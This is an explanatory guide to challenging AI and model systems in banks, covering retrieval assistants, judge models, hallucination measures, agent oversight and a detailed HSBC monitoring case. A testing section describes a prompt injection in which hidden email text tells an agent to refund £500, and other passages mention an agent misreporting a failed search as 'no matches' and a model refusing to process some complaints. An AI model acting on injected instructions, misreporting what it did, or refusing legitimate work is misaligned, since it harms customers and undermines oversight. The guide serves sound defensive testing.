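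Time per case can show that proper review is impossible. If five reviewers each have 150 hours a month for 10,000 files, they average 4.5 minutes per file. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, the lender needs about 17 reviewers or fewer files. Under the ICO's toolkit, reviewers should have a manageable caseload. When there is enough time overall, the challenger should check individual records for rushed reviews, such as 40 files approved in ten minutes. A long review time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it. Giving people more time may also not help them catch more errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the frequency of automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting mistakes were larger.

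### Following overrides to their outcomes

The ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. A challenger can use the log to check whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose reviewers approved 100 loans that the model would have refused. The model predicted 30 defaults, the lender breaks even at 20, and only 10 borrowers defaulted. The reviewers knew something useful, and their written reasons may suggest a new input for the model.

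When a reviewer overrides the system to refuse a loan, the lender has no repayment record to check the decision against, so it can send those files for blind second review or approve a random sample of them. It should also compare overrides between groups of applicants. Green cites research in which US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals also acted partly on their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant.

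Finally, the challenger can work out how many hours of review it takes to gain one correct decision. With the poor model, reviewers correct 150 wrong decisions and change 50 correct ones to wrong, so 750 hours of work produce a net gain of 100 correct decisions, or one for every seven and a half hours. The lender might gain more by using some of that time to repair the model and giving the remaining reviewers fewer files.

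## Challenging language models and AI agents

Unlike a credit model, which gives each applicant a score, a language model produces text, and an agent built on one can also take actions. The four questions of effective challenge still apply, but the tests change, partly because the model is only one part of the system. A typical bank assistant searches the bank's documents, adds the passages it finds to the user's question, sends both to a supplier's language model and filters the reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An agent also uses tools, such as a customer database or a payment system, to carry out a task in several steps.

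### Tracing questions through the system

An assistant can give a wrong answer because the right document never reached the model. The document may be missing from the search index, or the search may rank it too low. Software may also cut the relevant passage from a long input to fit a length limit. Even when the model receives the passage, it may refuse to answer, or a content filter may block the reply.

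Counting at each step also works here, with questions in place of records. Suppose a challenger writes 200 questions about a bank's policies, each with an answer in one known document. The answers should appear only in the bank's own documents, because a model can correctly answer a question from its training data even when the search fails.

| Step | Questions lost | Questions remaining |
|---|---|---|
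| Questions with a known answer | – | 200 |
| Document missing from the index | 12 | 188 |
| Search does not return the passage | 18 | 170 |
| Software cuts the passage from the input | 10 | 160 |
| Model refuses or filter blocks the reply | 10 | 150 |
| Answer is wrong | 10 | 140 |

The assistant answers 70% of the questions correctly. When the model receives the right passage and its reply gets through, it is right 93% of the time (140 of 150). A developer who tests the model by giving it the right passage could therefore report a figure close to 93%. A better model would fix at most 20 of the 60 failures, because the other 40 happen before the model has the text it needs.

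Users may not notice when a search fails. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, warn that a search can return irrelevant passages that resemble the right ones, leading to a confident but unsupported answer. For example, the assistant might quote last year's lending policy because the current one is a scanned document that the index can't read. To check whether the model misses text in long inputs, the challenger can put the same fact at the start, middle and end of a long file in turn, and ask about it each time.

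A language model's refusals can remove the most serious cases from a team's records. Suppose a compliance team uses a language model to sort customer complaints, and the model refuses to process any that describe sexual exploitation. If the software drops those complaints, the monthly totals will look complete without them. The team should count refusals and blocked replies separately, by subject, and send the cases to a person.

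An agent can lack a tool or permission it needs. If it can't open the sanctions database, it may report that it found no matches, which is true but misleading. A challenger can remove the agent's access to the database in a test environment and check whether its report changes from "no matches" to "could not search".

### Repeating the same question

A credit model normally gives the same application the same score every time, but a language model may answer the same question differently. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the software uses in choosing each word. At zero, it should always choose the most likely word, but Anthropic's documentation, which *GYROval* (2026) quotes, warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The computers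 process requests in batches, and batch size can slightly alter the calculations. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on financial tasks, running each condition 16 times. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the largest model's consistency was only 12.5% (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%). With only 16 runs, the small models' true consistency could still be as low as about 81%. At a slightly higher temperature, database queries stayed stable but answers about company filings varied.

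Many differences in wording are harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct. A challenger should therefore count changes in the decision, the figures or the sources cited. Khatchadourian and Franco used a separate measure that ignored wording but counted changes in citations and differences of more than 5% in figures.

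A language model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made answers more consistent but had no clear link with accuracy. Setting the temperature to zero helps an auditor reproduce an answer, but the auditor still has to check whether it is right.

If an assistant answers 95 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 89% to 98%, so a bank that requires 95% accuracy can't yet tell whether the assistant meets the standard. Asking ten questions ten times each also gives 100 answers, but much less evidence about accuracy, because a question the assistant always gets wrong counts as ten errors. The challenger needs many different questions to measure accuracy and repeated runs to measure stability. Even if an assistant has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly each time, there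 is a 40% chance that at least one of ten customers who ask it will get a wrong answer.

Customers also ask the same question in different ways. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, for one small OpenAI model at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs rose from 0.24 with exact repeats to 0.57 with altered inputs. The challenger should write several versions of each question, including some with spelling mistakes or missing details, and check whether the substance of the answer changes.

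### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers update their models often, so a bank has to repeat its tests. Suppose the assistant gets 95 of 100 questions right before an update and 90 of a new set of 100 afterwards. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 2. With 1,000 questions each time and the same percentages, the fall would be between about 3 and 7 points. Results for agents also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each agent ten times on the same tasks and concluded that a 3-point improvement on a single run could be due to chance, even at temperature zero.

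Asking the same questions before and after the update makes the comparison more precise and shows which answers changed. An overall improvement can hide a fault that matters to a particular user. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index in November. But it scored 14 points lower on one question-answering test because it was more likely to omit key facts. The second result would matter more to a bank that uses the model to summarise customer files.

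A supplier can also change its published test results. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had revised figures for another of its models after launch. A buyer that relies on such figures should keep a dated copy and record which version of the model they describe.

### Thresholds in search, filters and handovers

Language-model systems contain thresholds that users rarely see. A search step may pass on only the five best passages, or only those above a minimum similarity score. In the example above, the search failed to return the right passage for 18 questions. Raising the limit from five passages to ten might return the right passage for half of those questions, but the longer input could cause the software to cut other passages. After changing the limit, the developers should repeat the whole trace, not just the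 search test.

A content filter can block legitimate replies or let harmful ones through, so reviewers need samples of both blocked and unblocked replies. Handover rules, which decide when a person takes over, need the same kind of sampling. Suppose an assistant passes a conversation to staff when its best search result scores below 0.6. Reviewers can sample conversations that scored just above 0.6 and count how many needed a person. They also need a random sample of the rest, because a search can give a high score to the wrong document.

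Payzun and colleagues recommend defining correct, incomplete, unsafe and "escalation-worthy" behaviour before choosing measures. Otherwise two reviewers may disagree about whether a conversation should have been passed to a person, and the sample won't show whether 0.6 is a good threshold.

### Checking a model that acts as judge

People can't read every answer in a large test, so developers often use a second language model to grade them. This judge model might give each answer a score from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Somebody has to validate the score, because it is also a model's output.

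Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how a judge's mistakes distort the result. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers but also passes 30% of wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge passes 540 of those and 120 of the wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is 66% instead of 60%. If 900 are correct, the measured accuracy is 84% instead of 90%. An improvement of 30 percentage points is therefore measured as 18. This judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that.

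To correct the result, let *p* be the share of answers that the judge passes, *q₁* the share of correct answers that it passes, and *q₀* the share of wrong answers that it fails. The true accuracy is then

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

With *p* = 0.66, *q₁* = 0.9 and *q₀* = 0.7, the formula gives 0.36 ÷ 0.6, or 60%.

The challenger estimates *q₁* and *q₀* by asking people to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs plenty of both correct and wrong answers. With 100 of each, the method Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% range of about 50% to 70% for the accuracy in this example. Letting the judge grade an unlimited number of answers would narrow the range only to about 52% to 69%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels.

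People disagree with each other too, so a judge's agreement with people should be compared with their agreement with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), kappa between a judge and the combined view of five experts was 0.77 on one measure, which was within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 for pairs of experts.

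The direction of the judge's errors also matters. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had a person relabel 521 items from AI-written references. The person agreed with the judge on 80.4% of them (kappa 0.67). The judge was generally harsher than the person, so its errors did not cancel out. A challenger should ask whether replacing the judge's labels with human ones changes the overall result. In this study, doing so barely changed the overall accuracy figure.

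Human labels are still needed when two judges are used. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two judges agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses, more often than any two of the three human graders did on a smaller sample. But Payzun and colleagues warn that judges can share blind spots. The judges agreed least with people on requests with covert wording, so a good overall figure may not hold for the cases where a mistake matters most.

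Some faults in language models that grade answers are easy to find. These models may favour long answers, confident references, the first of two answers, or text from a related model. A challenger can take 50 answers known to be wrong, lengthen them or add invented references, and have the model grade them again. If the scores rise, the model is giving credit for something other than correctness.

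### How often models guess

Fluent text can make a guess look like knowledge. To measure how often models guess, Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions with short answers, such as dates, names and numbers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions. The models had no documents or search tools and were told to answer only if confident. Another model graded the answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

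The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

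In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate was therefore nine percentage points higher for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for the maximum effort setting, and the Google figures are for the high setting.

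The table shows why the rate alone can mislead. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use this score and the other published figures to calculate how many wrong answers each model gives.

| Model | Guessing rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
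| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Carbon gives even fewer wrong answers but leaves more questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, as with any other threshold.

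These figures show that a model may give a wrong answer when it should abstain, even when told to abstain. They don't predict how often a bank's assistant will be wrong when it has the bank's documents. A challenger can test this by including 100 questions that the documents don't answer, such as the fee for an account that doesn't exist, and counting how often the assistant invents an answer. Comparisons over time need the same questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed easy and publicly available questions from its test in October and added new ones, so earlier rates aren't directly comparable with later ones.

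### A model's account of its reasons

When asked how sure it is, a language model generates more text, which is not a reliable probability. Organisations that want to use this stated confidence to decide which cases need review should first test its calibration, as they would for any other score.

The same caution applies when a model explains its answer. Payzun and colleagues warn that a model acting as a judge can invent a rationale for an arbitrary score, and advise treating such explanations as "evidence, not truth". Suppose an assistant recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's income is unstable. As with an explanation tool, the challenger can change the income history to a stable one, but has to run the case several times. If the assistant still recommends refusal nearly every time and now cites the applicant's savings instead, income probably did not determine the original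 answer.

The challenger should also change details that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name. If the recommendation changes more often than it does between identical runs, the name is affecting the result. Without the identical runs, the challenger could mistake ordinary variation for discrimination.

### Reading an agent's record

An agent's final answer can look right even if the steps behind it were wrong. Suppose an agent reviews a money-laundering alert and reports that a large deposit came from a house sale. The record of its steps might show that it opened the sale documents of another customer with the same name. The conclusion might still be true, but the agent had no basis for it.

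Payzun and colleagues distinguish tests by how much evidence they use. A black-box test uses only the request and the final result. A grey-box test adds partial information, such as the passages the agent retrieved or a summary of its tool use. A white-box test covers the full record, including each tool call, the values the agent entered, the results returned, any retries and any handover to a person. They argue that the full record becomes more important as an agent gains power over real systems.

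The challenger should take this record from the software that ran the tools and from the systems the agent used, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. The review should cover a random sample of successful tasks as well as reported failures. For each task, the reviewer checks whether the agent chose the right tool, used the right customer's data, stayed within its permissions and handed over when it should have. Small error rates build up over long tasks. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of at least one error.

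Replaying a task with one part corrected helps find the cause of an error. If an agent reaches the right conclusion once the challenger supplies the correct document, the error probably came from the search.

### Testing limits and the ability to stop

Suppose an agent may refund customers up to £100 without approval. A challenger working in a test copy of the payment system could try several ways around the limit:

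- ask for a refund of £101
- ask for two refunds of £60 for the same complaint
- send an email containing hidden text that instructs the agent to refund £500.

The third is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The payment system itself should reject any refund above £100, because the model may not follow an instruction to stay below that limit. If the limit applies to each customer, the system also has to add up each customer's refunds.

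Passing such tests doesn't prove that the limit is secure. If 300 attempts fail, similar attempts could still succeed about 1% of the time, and an attacker will look for a method that nobody tested. Requiring a person to approve large actions adds protection only if that person catches the bad ones, and automation bias can stop them from doing so.

Staff also need to test whether they can stop the agent partway through a task. The challenger starts a long task, tells an operator to stop the agent at a random point, and records how many more actions it takes. An agent that performs ten actions a second will complete another 300 if stopping it takes 30 seconds. The challenger should also check for queued payments, other agents that the first one started, and records left half changed. Someone with authority to stop the agent has to be available whenever it runs, including at night.

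### The case for validating the whole application

Payzun and colleagues at Prometeia, a company with experience validating generative AI in financial institutions, argue that a bank should not approve a language-model system on benchmark scores alone. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, can help a bank choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the bank's own system finds the right documents, respects permissions or copes when a supplier is unavailable.

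They propose assessing five areas:

| Area | What a challenger examines |
|---|---|
| Data | Test cases and indexed documents, including gaps, duplicates and private information |
| Model design | Whether the model, search method and prompts suit the task |
| Performance | Correctness, use of sources, refusals, stability and the worst failures |
| Use and governance | Human oversight, version records, monitoring and the handling of changes |
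| IT implementation | Security, heavy demand, supplier failures and logs |

The evidence should support a decision to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it. Previously accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios should be tested again when the model, search software, prompt or tools change. The amount of work depends on the use, so an internal search assistant needs less than a system that helps assess borrowers.

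The authors rely on argument and their professional experience. They report no measured results and do not compare failures at banks that validated whole applications with failures at banks that tested only the model. Their employer may benefit if banks do more validation. Still, the central point is hard to dispute, because testing the model alone cannot detect a missing document or a payment limit that doesn't work. It is less clear how much each of the five areas contributes and whether the full process is worth its cost for low-risk uses. A bank can start to find out by recording which tests reveal faults that the others missed.

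US banks have had to develop much of this work themselves. On 13 April, *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. Four days later, the US agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that banks should still manage these systems under their existing risk and governance practices, and that the agencies planned to request information about them. The OCC's November framework for examiners has since given banks a clearer idea of what supervisors may ask.

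Singapore's authorities and banks have published more detailed advice. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released a toolkit in March 2026 with case studies from financial firms. It accompanies proposed guidelines on AI risk, and MAS was still reviewing responses to them at the time. Four days after the toolkit, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI, drawing on more than 30 uses at member banks. The handbook and an accompanying spreadsheet help a bank choose safeguards for a particular use and decide where to apply them, with worked examples on summarising documents and writing code. MAS also planned a working group with the industry to develop ways of managing newer risks, including those from agents.

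## Turning findings into changes, with HSBC as a worked case

A test can reveal a fault that nobody then corrects. According to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021) to HSBC's UK bank, a review in March 2010 found that the bank lacked staff who understood how the thresholds in its money-laundering monitoring worked. Eight years later, HSBC still had not sampled the transactions that those thresholds left unflagged. Staff who find a fault therefore need to write it up in a way that requires a manager to fix it or openly accept the risk, and that lets someone else check the fix.

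### The parts of a usable finding

Auditors and supervisors use similar templates for findings. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), a finding compares what should happen with what does happen, then gives the root cause, effect and significance. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for US bank examiners, sets out "Five Cs": concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment.

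A challenger's finding needs six parts to be usable. The table applies them to the bank in the earlier example, whose reviewers had sampled customers just below the old threshold of 0.10.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | The system does not flag the 3,000 customers a month who score between 0.05 and 0.10 |
| Evidence | Analysts reviewed a random 200 of them and found 16 suspicious; the list of files, the query and the model version are on record |
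| Consequence | The bank misses about 240 suspicious customers a month (95% range about 150 to 380), and reviewing the whole group would save about £90,000 more than it cost |
| Change requested | Bring these customers into monthly review |
| Owner and date | The head of financial crime, by 30 June |
| Closing test | The live threshold is 0.05, planted cases that score 0.06 reach the queue, and a random 200 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged customers include no more than 10 suspicious ones |

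The IIA expects enough evidence for another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. For a model, that usually means keeping the data and code as well as the result, because the developers may have retrained the model by the time anyone disputes the finding.

Stating the consequence in cases or money lets managers compare it with the cost of the fix. This matters more to US banks than it used to. The OCC now allows its examiners to issue a formal finding only for a substantive violation of law, or for a practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can still point out lesser weaknesses in policies or processes, but the bank doesn't have to act on them. A bank's own staff can apply a stricter standard, though a finding that mentions only missing paperwork may now be easier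 to ignore.

The requested change should deal with the cause as well as the symptom. If the bank set its threshold at 0.10 to match the number of reviewers, lowering it will not stop the bank from raising it again after the next budget cut. The OCC tells examiners to say what has to change without prescribing in detail how, and bans phrases such as "we recommend" because they make the action sound optional. It also limits each finding to one concern. Otherwise, a manager could fix the easy half and report that the work was nearly complete.

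When managers disagree with a finding, the IIA's standards let both sides record their positions, and auditors do not have to change their results without a valid reason. According to the IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, if managers accept more risk than the organisation has said it will tolerate, the head of internal audit takes the matter to senior management and then, if necessary, to the board. The decision about the risk remains with senior management and the board.

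### Choosing a remedy

A challenger can ask for five kinds of change:

- Correct the fault, for example by restoring a missing data feed or rewriting a rule.
- Recalibrate, by moving a threshold or correcting the probabilities. The finding has to specify which.
- Restrict the system's use, for example by excluding a new product until there is evidence that the model works on it.
- Add a manual control, such as a weekly review of the cases that the system cannot handle.
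- Suspend the system, or the part that is at fault.

The Federal Reserve also mentions closer monitoring and "overlays", which are adjustments staff make to a model's output. Correcting a fault may take months, while a restriction or a manual control can often start within days. Many findings therefore need an interim remedy and a permanent one, each with its own deadline.

A bank can stop a lending model from wrongly refusing people by suspending it, but suspending a detection rule can leave a risk unmonitored. In 2016 HSBC added six rules for risks specific to the UK. Four of them helped create a large backlog of alerts, and the bank paused those four in March 2018. After checking a sample of the waiting alerts, it left about 72,000 unreviewed for more than a year.

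A manual control can also fail. In 2015 HSBC tried to fill a gap in its monitoring of correspondent banking (handling payments for other banks' customers) by having staff review alerts from an existing rule. HSBC acknowledged that the rule could not identify the relevant risks, so staff were reviewing the wrong cases, however carefully they worked.

### The test that closes a finding

A finding should close when a test shows that the fix works, and the challenger should set the pass mark before seeing the result. In the table, the bank passes if a sample of 200 customers includes at most 10 suspicious ones. If the true rate just below the new threshold is 3%, the bank has about a 4% chance of failing. If the rate is still 8%, it has about a 7% chance of passing. A larger sample would reduce both risks.

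Once the OCC's examiners have confirmed that a bank has made the change and that it works, they must close the finding without waiting to see whether the improvement lasts. If the same fault returns within three years, they can record it as a repeat finding. This keeps corrected faults off the list of open findings. A fix can stop working after the finding closes, so an organisation's own staff can close the finding and schedule the same test for six months later.

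### How HSBC's system worked

In December 2021 the FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in its UK transaction monitoring between March 2010 and March 2018. HSBC did not dispute the FCA's findings.

The main system, the Customer Activity Monitoring Program (CAMP), examined an average of 273 million transactions a month. It ran "scenarios", fixed rules that looked for a pattern such as a sudden rise in a customer's spending. Each scenario had thresholds that varied by customer segment, and from 2016 HSBC set them with a statistical method. CAMP did not use machine learning, but many of HSBC's faults could also occur in a system built around a learned model.

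### Coverage on paper and in use

CAMP ran the same six scenarios from 2002 until August 2016. Under the bank's maintenance guide, dated September 2010, staff were supposed to consider at least once a year whether CAMP needed more scenarios, but HSBC did not assess the scenarios against its risks until 2014. It then found several gaps in what they covered, including repeated payments in round amounts and activity that did not match what the customer had led the bank to expect.

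One customer's case shows what those gaps could let through. In April 2010, CAMP raised no alert when a construction company director with an income of £40,000 received 16 payments in one day, eight of £10,000 and eight of £5,000. The director later pleaded guilty to VAT fraud.

HSBC introduced 15 new scenarios in 2016 and assessed them on a sample of just over 17,000 suspicious activity reports that it had filed in the previous year. The scenarios covered 88% of the reports, but once HSBC applied the thresholds, they would have identified only about 10%. The thresholds excluded about 13,000 reports that matched a scenario, far more than the roughly 2,000 that matched none.

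A manager who saw only the 88% could reasonably have believed that the new system would catch most known types of case. A challenger should have asked how many of those 17,000 cases would raise an alert with the settings about to go live. Even that test would have covered only activity the bank had already detected and reported.

HSBC later calculated that its scenarios covered 94% of the risk indicators on its list. This figure was also misleading, because it did not reflect how serious the missing indicators were. The same assessment found 124 high-risk gaps, including a possible sign of modern slavery.

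### Thresholds that customers could hardly reach

In 2011 an independent reviewer appointed by the regulator found more than 2.8 million threshold settings in CAMP, so many that it was almost impossible to test them all. One person checking a setting every minute would need more than 25 years, working full-time. Staff also neglected the settings. In February 2011, 7% of customer segments had no thresholds, and by 2016 more than three quarters of the thresholds had not changed since 2012 or earlier.

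The new scenarios needed far fewer thresholds, but HSBC set some 16,000 in a week. A team of ten working 40 hours each would have had 90 seconds per threshold. Some scenarios then produced too many alerts. One scenario meant to detect large transactions could include payments as small as £25, and nearly 35% of its alerts took more than 90 days to review.

Other thresholds were so high that an alert was almost impossible. In one scenario, 5.4 million retail customers would have triggered an alert only if their yearly peak activity had increased by 500,000%. A customer with a peak of £1,000 would have had to reach about £5 million. In another scenario, customers who typically spent £19,322 a month would have had to spend more than £153 million.

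To find such thresholds, a challenger can calculate what a typical customer in each segment would have to do to trigger each rule. This requires only the threshold and the customer's usual activity. A spreadsheet could do it for all 16,000 thresholds and sort the results, which would put the £153 million near the top.

HSBC later rated these extreme thresholds a low-risk issue. That rating could be right if other scenarios would catch the same behaviour, which the bank could check by planting test cases. The FCA, however, described some of the affected scenarios as effectively providing no coverage.

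### Alerts that nobody saw

HSBC had designed suppression rules to remove alerts that were unlikely to matter. By 2015 the rules were discarding 67% of the alerts CAMP generated in the UK.

In 2011 HSBC discovered that one rule was suppressing every alert for retail accounts in Wales and had discarded 89,000 of them. When staff reviewed these alerts, they had to file 1,780 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 50 alerts. The bank could not establish why anyone had created the rule.

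The other rules seem to have been better targeted. HSBC later reviewed 100,000 of the 4.4 million alerts suppressed between 2008 and 2016, including all those for high-risk customers, and filed 68 reports, or about one for every 1,500 alerts reviewed. Most suppressed alerts were therefore probably not worth reporting. But the reports included one on a customer with potential links to a known terrorist organisation, and until the review HSBC knew little about what the rules were discarding.

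A challenger should ask how many alerts each rule discards, which customers those alerts concern and what reviewers find in a sample of them. A count by region would have exposed the Welsh rule immediately, because no retail alerts from Wales were reaching the queue. A random sample of 200 Welsh alerts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one worth reporting, compared with about 13% for a sample of the same size from the wider group.

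### Transactions that arrived incomplete

From August 2016 to March 2018, two of the new scenarios failed to monitor about 24 million cash transactions worth £24.5 billion. The transactions reached CAMP, but the cash amount was missing from the field the scenarios needed. A useful check is to compare how many transactions each scenario examined last month with how many it should have examined. Comparing the number of records sent with the number received would not have revealed this failure.

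### Why fewer alerts need not mean less detection

HSBC eventually retuned CAMP's thresholds, but the new ones did not go live until after March 2018. Its analysis before the change showed that average monthly alerts would fall by 48%, from 319,127 to 164,736. Once the new thresholds were in use, about 13% of the retail and commercial customers who triggered alerts would not have done so under the old ones.

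With a single score and threshold, as in the earlier bank example, cutting alerts cannot increase detection. But HSBC had thousands of thresholds. To halve alerts and still flag new customers, the retuning must have made some rules harder to trigger and others easier. The invented example below shows how this can improve detection, assuming the two rules catch different people.

| Rule | Alerts before | Suspicious customers before | Alerts after | Suspicious customers after |
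|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments, threshold too low | 10,000 | 100 | 4,500 | 90 |
| Change in behaviour, threshold out of reach | 0 | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 140 |

Alerts fall by half, and the number of suspicious customers caught rises by 40%. Reviewers may reach the remaining alerts sooner. HSBC took on about 650 people to help with the extra alerts in 2016, but a very large number of alerts still became overdue.

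HSBC cut its alerts without leaving more people unmonitored, but its figures do not show that it caught more criminals. The number of customers with alerts stayed roughly the same, so about as many customers must have stopped triggering alerts as started. The FCA does not say how many in either group were suspicious. After any retuning, a challenger should ask which customers have started to trigger alerts, which have stopped, and what reviewers found in a sample of each group.

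### Why the findings stayed open

HSBC received repeated warnings about its thresholds, and each attempt to deal with them stalled.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Too little expertise to understand the thresholds | A guide in September required yearly reviews, which staff did not adequately carry out |
| July 2011 | Too many settings to test | A full review began in late 2012, but faults in the system's design and data had to be fixed first |
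| 2014 | Thresholds ineffective, with no defined process for tuning them | New scenarios went live in August 2016, but HSBC postponed the tuning |
| After August 2016 | Far more alerts than staff could review | HSBC put the tuning on hold until a further programme, which finished after March 2018 |

HSBC took threshold tuning out of the 2016 project to get the new scenarios running sooner. This was a reasonable aim, because the old scenarios left serious gaps. HSBC planned to tune the thresholds seven months after launch, once it had data from the new system. But the delay left the bank with thresholds that reduced its coverage of known cases from 88% to about 10%. When a project drops a task, the finding that the task was meant to close needs a new owner, a new date and an interim control. HSBC could have started by manually lowering the most extreme thresholds.

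Missing records slowed the work further. When HSBC reviewed its suppression rules in 2013, staff had to reconstruct the logic and often could not find a business reason for a rule. In July 2017 the bank launched a separate monitoring system for correspondent banking, and again did not document why it had chosen the thresholds, although reviewers had reported the same problem in 2011. It had based the thresholds on how many alerts they would produce, without considering whether they would catch suspicious activity.

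HSBC also introduced fixes without testing them properly. One new scenario looked for structuring, in which criminals split their money into several transactions to avoid detection. Just over half of the transactions it flagged were single ones. The bank noticed this nine months after launch but left the scenario running because some of the alerts still led to valid reports. It could have found the fault before launch by testing the scenario on a few invented customers with one transaction each. Even the programme that retuned CAMP did no below-threshold testing.

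Sometimes HSBC took too long to implement a decision in the system. In February 2014 it decided to stop suppressing alerts for high-risk customers, but the change took effect only in October 2015. Senior managers recognised in 2015 that the risk was real, after press reports about a customer whose three alerts the rules had discarded. The 1,780 reports from Wales had been available as evidence since 2011.

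At U.S. Bank, managers stopped the tests that showed its thresholds were too high. The FCA does not accuse HSBC's managers of anything similar. It describes the repair programme as a key priority for the board and says HSBC tripled the number of people working on transaction monitoring. The people running the programme seem to have had money and senior support, but several faults went unfixed because nobody had to pass a test before moving on to the next project.

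The FCA acknowledged that the programme's new scenarios significantly increased coverage and that monitoring was better after 2016 than before. It also credited HSBC with a new system for checking and mapping data before they entered CAMP and a better way of grouping customers by business line, type, past activity and risk.

The FCA has since updated its guide to financial crime controls, with effect from 29 November 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Policy Statement on Changes to Financial Crime Guide*. TLT's *FCA consults on updates to the Financial Crime Guide* describes the proposals, which included questions to help firms check the triggers in their automated systems and examples of good practice for switching to a new system.

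The first HSBC finding, a lack of staff who understood the thresholds, could have been closed using a simple test. A challenger would pick 50 thresholds at random and ask the staff responsible to explain each one from the records, work out what a typical customer would have to do to reach it, and show the latest results from cases above and below it. Hiring a specialist or running a training course would not have closed the finding unless staff could then pass the test.

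## Who needs which skills and how to test for them

Most work on challenging an AI system doesn't require a statistician. A compliance officer doesn't need to know how to build a model to discover that a payment product never reached the monitoring system. But somebody has to be able to test the model itself, and HSBC went for years without enough people who understood even its model's thresholds. An organisation therefore has to decide what each person must be able to do alone, what they must be able to judge, and what they can hand to someone else.

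### Skills by role

The table shows one way a bank could divide the skills among roles, using the four questions of effective challenge. It lists the minimum for each role, and a small firm may have to combine roles.

| Question | Role | Must do unaided | Must be able to judge | May delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is left out? | Compliance officer | List the products, customers and risks that the system should cover | Whether the reason for an exclusion still holds | Database queries |
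| | Model validator | Count records at each step and plant test cases | Whether missing records also distorted the training data | Extracting the data |
| | Internal auditor | Repeat one count, starting from the source systems | Whether the validator started from a complete list of products | Counts across all systems |
| | Senior manager or board member | Ask what share of customers and transactions the system covers | Whether to accept a known exclusion | All the counting |
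| How does the model behave? | Compliance officer | Change an input in a test copy and record the effect | Whether the test cases resemble real customers | Statistical tests |
| | Model validator | Test later periods, subgroups and extreme inputs | Whether a simpler model would do as well | Routine repeat tests |
| | Internal auditor | Repeat one test from the validator's file | Whether a bad model could have passed the tests | Building a comparison model |
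| | Senior manager or board member | Ask where the model performs worst | Whether to restrict its use | All the testing |
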